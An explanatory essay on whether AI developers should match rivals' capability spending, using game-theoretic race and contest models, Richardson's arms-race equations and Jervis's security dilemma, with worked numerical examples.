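# Should AI developers match their rivals' capability spending when the risks fall unequally?

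## What does matching a rival mean, and how can exposure differ?

Suppose that an AI company, A, doubles the budget for training its next system from $10 billion to $20 billion. Its competitor B, which spent $4 billion last time, can match A, outspend it, spend less, or propose a limit that binds them both. States have faced the same choice whenever a neighbour built more ships or missiles, and most of the theory about it comes from the study of arms races. With AI, however, the technology itself might cause a catastrophe, which would hit the company that held back as hard as the one that raced. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from that appeal in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and identify the obstacle to it, which is that each firm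 may expect its rival to press ahead if it slows.

### What B could match

Matching means setting one's own spending or capability by a rival's, and a developer can match spending alone in more than one way. Suppose A doubles its budget from $10 billion to $20 billion while B is spending $4 billion. B could also spend $20 billion, or it could keep its old ratio to A, two dollars for every five, and spend $8 billion. Copying A's rate of growth also brings B to $8 billion, since both budgets double, but the gap between them doubles too, from $6 billion to $12 billion.

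Besides money, B might try to match its rival's compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems), capability (what the finished systems can do) or rate of improvement in capability. Here "capability spending" means the money and compute used to make systems more capable, excluding what a company spends on safety or on serving its customers.

Equal spending need not buy equal capability. Suppose B matches A's $20 billion but pays a quarter more for each unit of compute. It ends up with 80 units to A's 100. If B's training methods are also half as efficient, its 80 units do the work of 40. On the other hand, a follower that learns from the leader's published work may reach the same capability for less money. Money is also only one of several factors in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that models two states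 competing over AI and combines computing power, research progress and national income into a single "capability gap".

A firm can also match its rival's rate of progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so two firms that both develop at top speed stay as far apart as they began. If A stands at 10 and B at 7, and each gains one unit a month, B is still three units behind after five years. A's lead, meaning the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability, stays at three months. To draw level, B has to move faster than A for a while. While B is behind, the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, advances at A's pace whatever B does.

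B would probably most like to match A's capability, but that is hard to observe. B can read about A's budget in the news, while a system that A has trained but not released may stay secret for months. Fudenberg and Koh study a version of their model with a delay in observing rivals and find that a longer delay makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

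### What each side stands to lose

Whether B should match at all depends on what it would lose in two different events. *Threat exposure* is what an actor would lose if its rival gained a decisive lead. *Hazard exposure* is what it would lose in a catastrophe caused by the technology, whoever built it. Higher threat exposure is a reason to spend more to avoid falling behind. Higher hazard exposure is a reason for restraint, since faster development by anyone, including the actor itself, may make the catastrophe more likely. An actor can be highly exposed in both ways, which gives it strong reasons both to race and to hold back.

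Roussel and colleagues use two quantities that come close to these. Their "winner's advantage" runs from 0, where coming second is no disadvantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Their "cost of uncontrolled ASI" (artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human performance in nearly all economically relevant work) has no such limit. It can exceed the value of winning safely because, they reason, the collapse of civilisation would do more harm than any strategic gain could do good.

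Britain before the First World War is a clear example of a state's threat exposure. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the classic article on how measures that make one state safer can make another less safe, Jervis (1978) recounts what the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king. Grey said that if the German navy ever became superior to Britain's, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was only half right, because Germany had colonies and overseas trade that the British navy could seize. Germany's exposure was therefore lower than Britain's but well above zero. Hazard exposure was small for both countries, since a battleship posed little danger to the country that built it.

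Jervis argues that a state with low threat exposure, one that can survive being cheated or surprised, can wait to see what others do and "need not match" their arms in peacetime. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait until an aggressor made its intentions clear before reacting. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would have been in grave danger by then. People can also disagree about how exposed a state is. American opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb thought that the United States would stay safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought catastrophe would be almost certain.

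Company A might earn all its revenue from selling access to its AI system, to customers who can switch to a better one in an afternoon. Its threat exposure would be close to the value of the whole firm. Company B might be a conglomerate with a dozen other profitable businesses. It would survive years in second place, but a catastrophe that wrecked the economy would destroy those businesses too. B's threat exposure is lower than A's, at least as a share of the firm, and its hazard exposure is higher. A start-up close to bankruptcy would be the opposite extreme from B, because it has a great deal to gain from a lead and very little left to lose in a catastrophe.

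A company's hazard exposure is limited to what it owns, and its owners' exposure to what they have invested, though they may also weigh the risk to their own lives. The harm to everyone else can be many times larger and never appears in the company's accounts. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster affects the two firms only by permanently ending their profits. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took any of society's losses into account. States have a milder version of the same problem, since a government is responsible for its own citizens and usually gives less weight to harm to foreigners.

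### Four games

Working out how exposure affects a decision requires two ideas from game theory. A *best response is* the choice that serves an actor best, given what its rival does. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no actor gains by changing only its own choice. A game may have several equilibria. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, even though one of them would have preferred the other shop. An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it.

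To simplify, A and B can each either *hold* (keep capability spending where it is) or *spend* (raise it). The tables below rank the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's rank first. The stories behind the first three tables come from *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), by the political scientist Oye.

In the **prisoner's dilemma**, the police hold two suspects and can prove only a minor charge. If both stay silent, both get light sentences. If only one talks, he goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both talk, both get moderate sentences.

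| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds | B spends |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A spends | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Spending is each side's best response whatever the other does, so both spend, though both would have preferred that neither did. B would have spent even if A had held back, so A's budget explains less of B's decision than B might claim, even though B appears from outside to be matching A.

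In the **stag hunt**, or assurance game, hunters surround a stag. They catch it only if all stay at their posts, but any hunter can leave to chase a rabbit.

| Stag hunt | B holds | B spends |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A spends | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A and B each do best to match the other, holding if the other holds and spending if the other spends. This makes two equilibria, and the one where both hold is better for everybody. Which one they reach depends on whether each trusts the other to hold.

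In **chicken**, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face.

| Chicken | B holds | B spends |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A spends | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

B now does best by doing the opposite of A, holding if A spends and spending if A holds, so matching is its worst response. Threatening to match may still help B, provided A believes the threat and holds first.

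**Deadlock** has no story, and barely needs one. Both sides prefer an open race to mutual restraint.

| Deadlock | B holds | B spends |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A spends | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

In deadlock, both rivals spend, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but neither regrets it, and each would consider itself worse off under a limit. Oye relays advice from fellow political scientist Harrison Wagner that people who see a conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why the parties missed a common interest.

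Accumulated risk can turn a deadlock into a game in which both players do better if both are safe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which a player earns 2.4 in a round for developing unsafely against a safe rival, 2 if both are unsafe, 1 if both are safe, and 0.6 for being safe alone. This is the order of payoffs in a deadlock. Over the whole game, though, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping the risk they have built up. Once that risk passes about 13 per cent, both would have done better to be safe, even though the unsafe choice still earns more in every round.

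Writers on AI have used most of these games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then disputes that case. Writers still disagree about which game describes AI development.

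All of this assumes a single round. Over repeated rounds, matching can become a policy of answering restraint with restraint and spending with spending. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, that policy can sustain restraint on both sides, because a side that abandons it now suffers for it later. Oye thinks the policy suits military budgets fairly well, since this year's budget seldom changes what a rival can do next year. It does not suit surprise attacks, which may leave no next round. The policy also requires each side to see what the other has done and to be able to respond in kind. Cutting spending can be harder than raising it, since Oye observes that arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even to reciprocate a rival's restraint.

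### When the two sides are in different games

The tables so far give A and B the same preferences, which real rivals rarely have. In this invented example, a lead is worth 20 to whoever gets it, and neither side gains a lead if both spend. The chance of a catastrophe is zero if both hold, 5 per cent if one side spends and 20 per cent if both do. A has a threat exposure of 60 and a hazard exposure of 100, while B has 10 and 200. If A spends alone, it gains 20 from the lead and loses 5 per cent of 100 to the risk, for a net gain of 15. B loses 10 to A's lead and another 10 to the risk, which is 5 per cent of 200. The other entries are calculated the same way.

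| | B holds | B spends |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 0, 0 | −65, 10 |
| A spends | 15, −20 | −20, −40 |

A's payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, so A spends regardless of what B does. B's payoffs are ordered as in chicken. If A spends, B loses 20 by holding back and 40 by matching. The only equilibrium therefore has A spending and B holding back. B holds back because, although it dislikes A's lead, it dislikes the extra danger from a two-sided race more.

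Matching spares B its threat exposure but raises the chance of catastrophe by 15 percentage points, so B does better to match when its threat exposure is greater than 0.15 times its hazard exposure, which for B means a threat exposure above 30. An actor with high exposure to both can face a third game, the stag hunt. With a threat exposure of 90 and a hazard exposure of 500, it would hold if its rival held and spend if its rival spent. The two sides' positions in the race can also lead them to act differently. Roussel and colleagues find that, in one region of their model, the state in front pauses while the state behind races, even though both consider a catastrophe equally bad.

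These results also depend on whether each developer counts only its own loss or the loss to everyone. Suppose that A and B are companies and that a catastrophe would cause a total loss of 500, with 100 falling on A, 200 on B and 200 on outsiders. If A counted the full 500 as its own loss, it would hold whatever B did, because a 5 per cent chance of losing 500 outweighs a lead worth 20. But B, still counting only its own 200, would spend, because a lead over a rival that holds would leave it 10 better off. Both companies hold only if both count the full 500.

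## What do models of arms spending predict when the sides are unequal?

A state or company that decides to spend in response to a rival still has to decide how much. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began putting that problem into equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His work on conflict became widely known only after his death, when *Arms and Insecurity* came out in 1960. His two equations have since shaped how most analysts think about arms races, as Smith (2020) recounts in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*.

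### Richardson's equations

Take two states, North and South. North spends x a year on arms and South spends y. Richardson's equations give the speed at which each budget changes:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first line, dx/dt, is the rate at which North's spending rises or falls. The term ky is North's **reaction** to South's spending. The more South spends, the faster North raises its own spending, and k measures the strength of this response. The term −ax is **fatigue**, which slows the growth of North's budget more as the budget gets larger. The constant g is **grievance**, pressure to spend that comes from old quarrels or ambitions and would exist even if South had no arms. South's equation has the same terms, with its own constants l, b and h.

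The two states can differ in any of these numbers. A state highly exposed to threats would probably react strongly, and a rich one would probably tire slowly.

Spending settles when neither budget is changing. Setting both rates to zero gives ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. Substituting the second into the first and collecting terms gives the resting point:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

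With positive grievances, both budgets are positive at the resting point only if ab is greater than kl. The same condition determines whether spending moves towards that point. Suppose North raises its budget by 1 and keeps it there. South's budget then rises by l/b, at which point its extra fatigue cancels its extra reaction. This gives North a reason to add k/a for every unit South added, so one round of responses multiplies the original increase by (k/a) × (l/b). If ab is greater than kl, that product is below 1, so each increase is smaller than the one before and spending settles. If the product is above 1, the increases keep growing and spending rises without limit.

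Now put in some numbers. Let a and b both be 0.5, let g and h both be 1, and let South react strongly, with l at 0.8. South then ends up adding 1.6 for every 1 that North adds. The outcome depends on North's reaction, k:

| North's reaction (k) | North settles at | South settles at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 7.8 | 14.4 | 6.7 |
| 0.3 | 80 | 130 | 50 |
| 0.3125 or more | no ceiling | no ceiling | |

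Raising k from 0.2 to 0.3 makes both budgets about ten times as large. When k is 0.2, each increase in one side's budget leads, through the rival's response, to a further increase 64 per cent as large. When k is 0.3, the further increase is 96 per cent as large, so the increases take far longer to die away.

South reacts with the same strength in every row, but North can keep the race bounded on its own by reacting weakly. With k at 0.2, it could do so against a rival whose reaction was as high as 1.25.

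The drawback for North is that it stays behind, though how far behind depends on the measure. When k goes from 0.2 to 0.3, North's budget rises from 54 to 62 per cent of South's, but the gap between the two budgets grows from 6.7 to 50. A state therefore has some reason to react harder if it cares about the ratio of forces, and to react less if it cares about the absolute gap.

A state that eventually adds one unit for each unit its rival adds has k/a equal to 1. If both states do this, the product of their ratios is exactly 1, and any grievance on either side sends both budgets up forever. Otherwise, grievance affects only the level of spending. Doubling North's grievance to 2, with k at 0.2, moves the resting point to 13.3 and 23.3, but spending still levels off.

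Either government would find it hard to tell whether a ceiling exists. If time is measured in years, spending covers half the remaining distance to the resting point in about 7 years when k is 0.2, and in about 69 years when k is 0.3. An official watching the second race would see budgets grow for a whole career. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a time lag to the equations because states don't receive weapons the instant they decide on them. In the example, a lag in responding to the rival would further slow the approach to the resting point but wouldn't move that point, since spending is constant there.

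A third state can also make an arms race unstable, and Smith notes that this may happen even when each pair of states would be stable alone. Suppose that each of three states has a reaction of 0.3 to each rival and a fatigue of 0.5. Any two of them would settle, because the product of their reactions (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09) is less than the product of their fatigue (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). With all three, each state adds 1.2 (0.6 ÷ 0.5) whenever its two rivals add 1 apiece, so spending grows without limit. Before the First World War, Britain reacted to two rivals at once by aiming for a fleet as large as the next two navies combined.

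### Reflexes or choices?

Richardson's equations leave out whether further spending is worthwhile. He acknowledged this, describing them as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". A state in the model keeps reacting at rate k even when the contest costs it more than it could ever lose. Richardson suggested that runaway growth could end in war, but Smith points out that it could in principle also end in bankruptcy, which a finance minister would presumably foresee.

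In the model's defence, the economist Michael Intriligator derived equations of Richardson's type in 1975 from the best strategies of two sides preparing for a nuclear war. Spending that looks like an automatic reaction to a rival may therefore sometimes be the result of calculation. But the derivation holds only under particular assumptions about the two sides' goals, and it leaves the coefficients hard to interpret. The "fatigue" coefficient could represent economic exhaustion, the speed at which a state moves towards a target it has already chosen, or bureaucratic inertia. A policy that relied on an opponent's exhaustion would fail if the coefficient measured bureaucratic inertia instead.

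Some researchers doubt that states react much to each other's arms spending. Two budgets can rise together because each country has its own arms lobby, or because both fear a third country. The resulting curves may look exactly like those of an arms race. Smith judges that the statistical support for stable Richardson equations is limited.

Intriligator and Dagobert Brito argued in 1999 that new military technology should end the use of Richardson's approach. His equations implicitly assume constant or declining returns, so that each pound buys no more than the last. Under increasing returns, the side that is ahead gets more for each further pound. There may then be several equilibria, and an arms control agreement might move both sides from one with high spending to one with low spending. The weaker side also has a reason to look for a different technology instead of pursuing the leader's.

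The equations also leave out what each side stands to win or lose. In 1979 the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs proposed a "life-dinner principle" for arms races between species. A fox that fails to catch a rabbit loses only its dinner, but a rabbit that is caught loses its life, so natural selection acts more strongly on the rabbit. Smith sees a parallel in wars such as Vietnam, where the weaker side had more at stake. Contest models, which economists developed to study lobbying and other fights over a prize, include these stakes explicitly.

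### A contest with unequal stakes

Two companies, A and B, compete for a lead. A spends x1 and B spends x2, and neither gets its money back. In the simplest version of a contest devised by the economist Gordon Tullock, A's chance of winning is its share of the total, x1/(x1 + x2), as in a raffle where each dollar buys one ticket.

An actor's stake, V, is the difference between winning and losing, so it includes both what a lead would earn and the actor's threat exposure. If a lead is worth 20 to either company, and threat exposure is 80 for A and 5 for B, then A's stake, V1, is 100 and B's stake, V2, is 25.

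Companies in the same market often have unequal stakes. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985), a doctoral thesis, analyzes the standard case of a monopolist and a newcomer racing for a patent that would let the newcomer into the market. If the monopolist earns 100 alone and each company would earn 40 if they shared the market, the monopolist stands to lose 60 and the newcomer to gain 40. A monopoly usually earns more than two competitors do together, so the monopolist normally has more at stake.

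A's expected gain, measured against losing without having spent anything, is V1 × x1/(x1 + x2) − x1. One more dollar raises its chance of winning by x2/(x1 + x2)², so that dollar is worth V1 × x2/(x1 + x2)². A should go on spending until the next dollar brings back exactly one dollar, which gives (x1 + x2)² = V1 × x2. Taking the square root and rearranging produces A's best response:

x1 = √(V1·x2) − x2

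If B spends more than V1, the formula gives a negative number, so A should stay out. B's best response has the same form with the labels swapped.

In equilibrium both conditions hold, so V1 × x2 = V2 × x1. This means x1/x2 = V1/V2, so each side spends in proportion to its stake. The amounts are x1 = V1²V2/(V1 + V2)² and x2 = V1V2²/(V1 + V2)². With stakes of 100 and 25, A spends 16 and B spends 4.

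A then wins four times out of five, for an expected payoff of 80 − 16 = 64. B wins one time in five, for an expected payoff of 5 − 4 = 1. If B matches A's spending of 16, its chance of winning rises to one half, but its expected payoff falls to 12.5 − 16 = −3.5. B spends an extra 12 to raise its chance of winning by 30 percentage points, which is worth only 7.5 to it.

Richardson's South always raises its budget when North does. B's best response behaves differently:

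| A spends | 1 | 4 | 6.25 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's best response | 4 | 6 | 6.25 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

When A spends little, B should outspend it. As A's budget grows, B should at first spend more to protect its good chance of winning. Once A spends more than 6.25, a quarter of B's stake, B's best budget shrinks because each extra dollar improves its odds too little. In the table, B should match A exactly only at 6.25, where B's best budget peaks.

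A's best response also rises and then falls as its rival spends more, but because A has more at stake, it doesn't peak until B spends 25. At the equilibrium B spends only 4, so A would respond to an increase by spending more. If B spent 9, for example, A's best budget would go from 16 to 21. B, by contrast, would cut its budget if A spent more.

Given the chance to move first, B would therefore commit to spending less and A to spending more. If B can publicly fix its budget before A decides, its best choice is about 1.6, because A then cuts its own budget from 16 to about 10.9. B's expected gain rises from 1 to about 1.6, and A's rises from 64 to about 76.6. If A can commit first, its best choice is 25, at which B gives up and A's expected gain is 75. A's commitment has to be irrevocable, though, because A would want most of its money back once B had quit, and B might expect this and stay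 in.

Dari-Mattiacci (2013) examines contestants who differ in stakes, strength (how much an extra unit of effort achieves) and bargaining power. Suppose each dollar B spends achieves as much as four of A's. By the same algebra, A spends 25 and B spends 6.25, and each wins half the time. Their budgets keep the four-to-one ratio of their stakes, but both are higher because the contest is now even. Making the weaker company more efficient helps it and raises total spending from 20 to about 31.

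Bargaining can have a similar effect. Suppose the winner can sell the lead to the loser, perhaps through an exclusive licence, and the two split the gain from the sale equally. If B wins, it sells for 62.5, halfway between what the lead is worth to each, so winning is now worth 62.5 to B. A's stake falls to 62.5 as well, because if A loses, it can buy the lead and end up 37.5 better off than it would be without it. With equal stakes, each spends about 15.6, so the possibility of a sale raises total spending.

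A new rival also affects existing players differently. *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations* (2006) proves that adding a player to a Tullock contest uses up more of the prize in total and lowers each existing player's chance of winning, while a given player's spending may rise or fall. If a third company with a stake of 25 joins A and B, A's budget rises from 16 to about 17.3 and B's falls from 4 to about 2.5. If the third company's stake were 100, B would drop out, and A and the newcomer would spend 25 each.

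None of these results accounts for exposure to hazards, because the models all assume that the contest ends with a winner who can enjoy the prize. The evidence for them is also much weaker than their precision suggests. Smith observes that game theorists writing on arms races have mostly used historical examples to motivate their mathematics and have seldom tested it, whereas researchers have tested Richardson's equations extensively.

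### If the highest spender wins outright

The raffle gives small budgets a chance, since B wins a fifth of the time with a fifth of the money. If instead the bigger spender always wins and both sides still pay, the contest is what economists call an **all-pay auction**.

With stakes of 100 and 25, no fixed pair of budgets is an equilibrium. If B spends 10, A will spend slightly more than 10. B then does better to spend slightly more than A or to spend nothing. If B spends nothing, A will cut its budget to almost nothing, and B can then win with a small budget. So each side has to keep its budget unpredictable.

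In equilibrium, A spends an amount between 0 and 25, with every amount equally likely. B stays out three quarters of the time and otherwise picks from the same range with equal probability. Neither can do better by changing its plan. If B enters and spends z, it wins with probability z/25, so its expected winnings are z, the same as its spending. B therefore expects a net gain of zero whether it enters or not. If A spends z, it wins with probability 0.75 + z/100, so its expected net gain is 75 + z − z, or 75, whatever z is.

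On average A spends 12.5 and B about 3.1, and B wins one time in eight. B, the weaker company, stays out of the contest most of the time, but when it enters, it spends as much on average as A does.

A's stake has no effect on A's average spending here. If A's stake, V1, doubled to 200, A would still average 12.5, because B would never spend more than 25 and A would never need to. B, however, would stay out seven times in eight. In the raffle, by contrast, doubling A's stake raises A's budget from 16 to about 19.8. Inferring a company's stake from its budget therefore requires knowing how strongly spending determines the result.

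### If spending accumulates

Unlike a raffle ticket, which is good for one draw, research from last year still counts this year. Suppose A has already spent 20.25 on work that keeps its value. B's best response is then to spend 2.25. A need not add anything, because its best total against 2.25 would have been only 12.75. Money already spent commits A irrevocably, which a promise to spend might not do.

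A much smaller head start can be enough. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues examine a race between two equally able companies. The race would be profitable for one company alone, but both lose money if neither gives up. A company's chance of making a discovery grows with its accumulated experience, and both work at the same fixed speed, but one starts slightly earlier.

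The leading company will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even if its rival stays in, and from then on it will never quit. The rival can foresee this, so it does best to drop out at the start rather than pay for research it will later have to abandon. This happens however small the head start is, even though the follower's chance of making the discovery first would have been almost as good as the leader's. The result depends on the assumptions that a follower can't speed up to overtake and that a company that stops can't come back.

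### If laggards lose heart

Vickers compares the general problem to a running race in which running is painful. A runner who starts far behind may not bother, and the leader can then finish at a comfortable pace. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) model two players who take turns paying for progress towards a finishing line. The winner depends on how far each player has to go, but also on how much each values the prize, how heavily each discounts the future, and how efficiently each turns money into progress.

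The analysis starts at the finish and works backwards. If A is near enough to finish in one turn without spending more than the prize is worth to it, and B isn't, then B can't win and gives up. A is also safe slightly further back if it can move into that range and B can't move into the equivalent range on its own side. Repeating the argument divides all possible positions into "safety zones", where one player has in effect already won, and "trigger zones", where whoever moves first reaches safety. With very short turns, the trigger zones can shrink to a line.

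In one of Vickers's examples, progress rises with a fixed power of spending. If that power is one half, a company must spend four times as much to double its speed. Suppose both companies have the same discount rate, and the stakes are 100 for A and 25 for B. A could then start up to twice as far from the finish as B, and B would still give up. Anyone who predicted the winner by looking at which company was ahead on capability would therefore be wrong.

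After any opening jump, the winner moves exactly as it would without a rival. Its budget depends on the value of the prize and its own costs, and the loser spends nothing, so neither side meaningfully matches the other.

This changes when one side doesn't want the prize and only wants to keep its rival from getting it. Vickers calls this an "asymmetrical race", and it fits an actor that is exposed to a threat but has nothing to gain from a lead of its own. The blocker has a surprising advantage because the challenger must pay for the whole distance to the finish, while the blocker only has to reach a position from which it could credibly outdo any attempt to win. Once it is there, both stop spending. The challenger may not find it worth trying even if it is nearer to the finish, more efficient and keener on the prize.

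The standstill depends on the strong assumptions that each player knows the other's stakes and position exactly and that neither discounts the future. Vickers found that adding discounting made a full analysis too complicated, partly because a blocker that cares less about distant losses will spend less to prevent them. Secrecy would also weaken the blocker's threat if the blocker couldn't see the challenger start to move.

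Luck makes discouragement less abrupt. In another of Vickers's models, which he compares to a tug-of-war, the prize goes to the first player to get a certain number of stages ahead, and effort raises only the chance of completing the next stage. The players value the prize equally. Setting each one's effort at 100 when they are level, his solution gives:

| Leader's advantage | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of completing the next stage first |
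|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 stage | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 2 stages | 50 | 12.5 | 80% |
| 3 stages | 12.5 | 1.6 | 89% |

As the gap widens, the follower soon cuts its effort to almost nothing, though it never quits completely. The leader slows down too, because it has less to fear. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader likewise makes more effort than the follower, and both make more effort as the gap narrows. Helping the follower catch up would therefore make both sides spend more.

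### If laggards can leapfrog

A follower stays in the race if it has a real chance of taking the lead, for example through a lucky breakthrough. In a second model by Fudenberg and colleagues, research has two stages, such as finding a concept and then producing a working design, and a company must finish the first before starting the second. A company with less experience may find the concept first. Its chance of winning then rises above its rival's, sometimes by enough to make the former leader drop out. Depending on the costs and odds, a follower may drop out immediately, continue until a certain date, or never drop out.

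The other route is secrecy. In the third model, each company chooses how fast to work before it sees the other's choice for the same period. Suppose the prize is 100, and in each period a company can take one step for 8 or two steps for 20. The leader is one step from the end and the follower is two. If both reach the end in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

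If the leader were sure that the follower had quit, it would take the cheap single step. But then the follower could take two steps and force a tie. In equilibrium, the leader sprints 60 per cent of the time, and the follower sprints 24 per cent of the time and otherwise quits. The follower wins slightly less than 5 per cent of the time, and its expected gain is zero. The leader's expected gain is 80, compared with 92 if it had no rival.

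A follower two or more steps behind always drops out, because it can't catch up in a single burst of effort hidden from the leader. The shorter the delay before rivals see each other's progress, the smaller the gap a follower can close, and as the delay approaches zero, any lead makes the follower quit. Better information about a rival's progress can therefore end a race by leaving the follower no chance of catching up, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model it helps both companies hold back.

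In this model, a bigger prize has no effect on a follower that is two steps behind. It makes level companies sprint for longer and makes a follower one step behind more likely to keep trying. A tied company that sprints mostly duplicates its rival's work, so the extra effort is wasted unless an earlier discovery is worth the cost.

When companies compete for a series of innovations, the loser of one race can try again in the next. Vickers finds that whether the leader stays ahead depends on how intensely the companies compete on price. When price competition is intense, the company with lower costs usually has more to gain from the next innovation, so it tends to win again and extend its lead. When competition is milder, the company with higher costs may have the stronger incentive to win, and the two can keep overtaking each other.

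## When does answering a rival's build-up make a state safer?

In most of the race models above, each side knows what the other wants. But a government that sees its neighbour building missiles usually has to guess whether the neighbour is planning an attack or afraid of one. A response that would stop an attacker could provoke a neighbour that was only afraid.

### Deterrence or spiral?

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis contrasted two models of how rival states respond to each other's arms. In the **deterrence model**, the rival is an aggressor looking for weakness. If a state doesn't answer the build-up, the rival decides it can safely demand more, so matching helps prevent war. In the **spiral model**, the rival wanted only security. Matching frightens it into buying more weapons, which frighten the first state, and two countries with no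 real quarrel may end up fighting.

The spiral comes from the security dilemma. Jervis observes in his 1978 article that people within a country can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except burglars. States have few such measures. For example, a navy strong enough to protect its own country's shipping can also blockade another country's.

Leaders who miss this tend to take a rival's objections as evidence of aggressive intent. At a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson implied that only a country with a guilty conscience would object to it. The opposite mistake, underestimating a rival's aims, can be worse. Jervis thinks British leaders made it in the 1930s when they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War.

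Even sensible states can fall into a spiral, though. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Charles Glaser describes the dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) shows mathematically that a build-up can give even an unbiased rival good reason to be more afraid. Suppose a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that a state is greedy, and believes that greedy states build up 90 per cent of the time and security-seeking states 30 per cent. The rival should raise its estimate that the state is greedy to 75 per cent if the state builds up, and lower it to 12.5 per cent if the state refrains.

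However, if frightened states build as often as greedy ones, a state can't infer its rival's motives from a build-up. Each state in Kydd's model is therefore unsure what its rival wants and what its rival thinks of it. A state that wrongly assumes its rival trusts it will mistake a build-up driven by fear for one driven by greed.

Researchers who study whether arms races lead to war have mostly followed one account or the other. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, explicitly adopts neither and asks instead whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself and its other vital interests. If it is, the state is right to arm even if that provokes a war, because its other options are worse. A war that follows an arms race therefore doesn't prove that arming was a mistake. Glaser calls a build-up suboptimal if it suits the state's circumstances badly, and he thinks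 races of this kind make war unnecessarily likely.

Another political scientist, John Mearsheimer, objects that Glaser's broader theory is about what states should do and doesn't explain what they actually do. That seriously limits its use for predicting an arms race, but matters less to a government deciding whether to join one.

Whether a state should match a rival's build-up depends on the rival's motives. Suppose that matching leaves the state 60 units better off if the rival is greedy and 20 units worse off if the rival wants only security. Matching is then better than doing nothing if the rival is more than 25 per cent likely to be greedy. Both amounts depend heavily on the weapons involved.

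### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Jervis argues that two features of weapons and geography determine how severe the security dilemma is. One is the **offence-defence balance**, or whether it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its land than to protect one's own. The other is whether a state can tell the forces its rival would use to attack from those it would use to defend itself.

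The balance affects arms races by changing how much each side must spend to offset the other's arms. If 50 cents' worth of arms offsets a dollar's worth of the other side's, a state answers a rival's extra dollar with 50 cents, the rival answers with 25 cents, and the increases soon become negligible. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.20, the state adds $1.20, the rival adds $1.44, and the increases keep growing, as they do in Richardson's equations when the two sides' reactions outweigh their fatigue.

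The balance also determines whether striking first gives a state an advantage. If it does, states expect wars to be short, so they need large forces ready in advance. Even a rich state can't wait for clear evidence of a threat, because the war would be over before its factories had produced much.

Forts are clearly more useful for defence, and heavy mobile guns for attacking forts. Many weapons are harder to classify as offensive or defensive. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit planes that come within range, yet Egypt couldn't have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Even a fort can help an aggressor by guarding one border while the aggressor's army crosses another. Jervis still thinks the distinction is useful, because a state can ask whether a weapon helps an attacker more than a defender, and whether a rival that relied mostly on it would be dangerous.

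Combining the two features gives four situations, each with its own implication for matching:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces look alike** | Match quickly, and expect a high risk of war | Match partly or slowly |
| **Forces look different** | Buy defences if they are affordable, and watch for preparations to attack | Buy defences and ignore most of the rival's spending |

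When attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive forces look alike, peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and may have to behave like them. Europe before 1914 came close to this, largely because its leaders believed attack had the advantage. The war showed that trenches and machine guns favoured defence, but by then the leaders had already armed and mobilised early because of their mistaken belief.

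Jervis thinks most periods of history resemble the top right of the table, where offensive and defensive forces look alike but defence has the advantage. A state in that position can be safe with fewer arms than its rival, and keeping fewer shows that it can't attack, at least for now.

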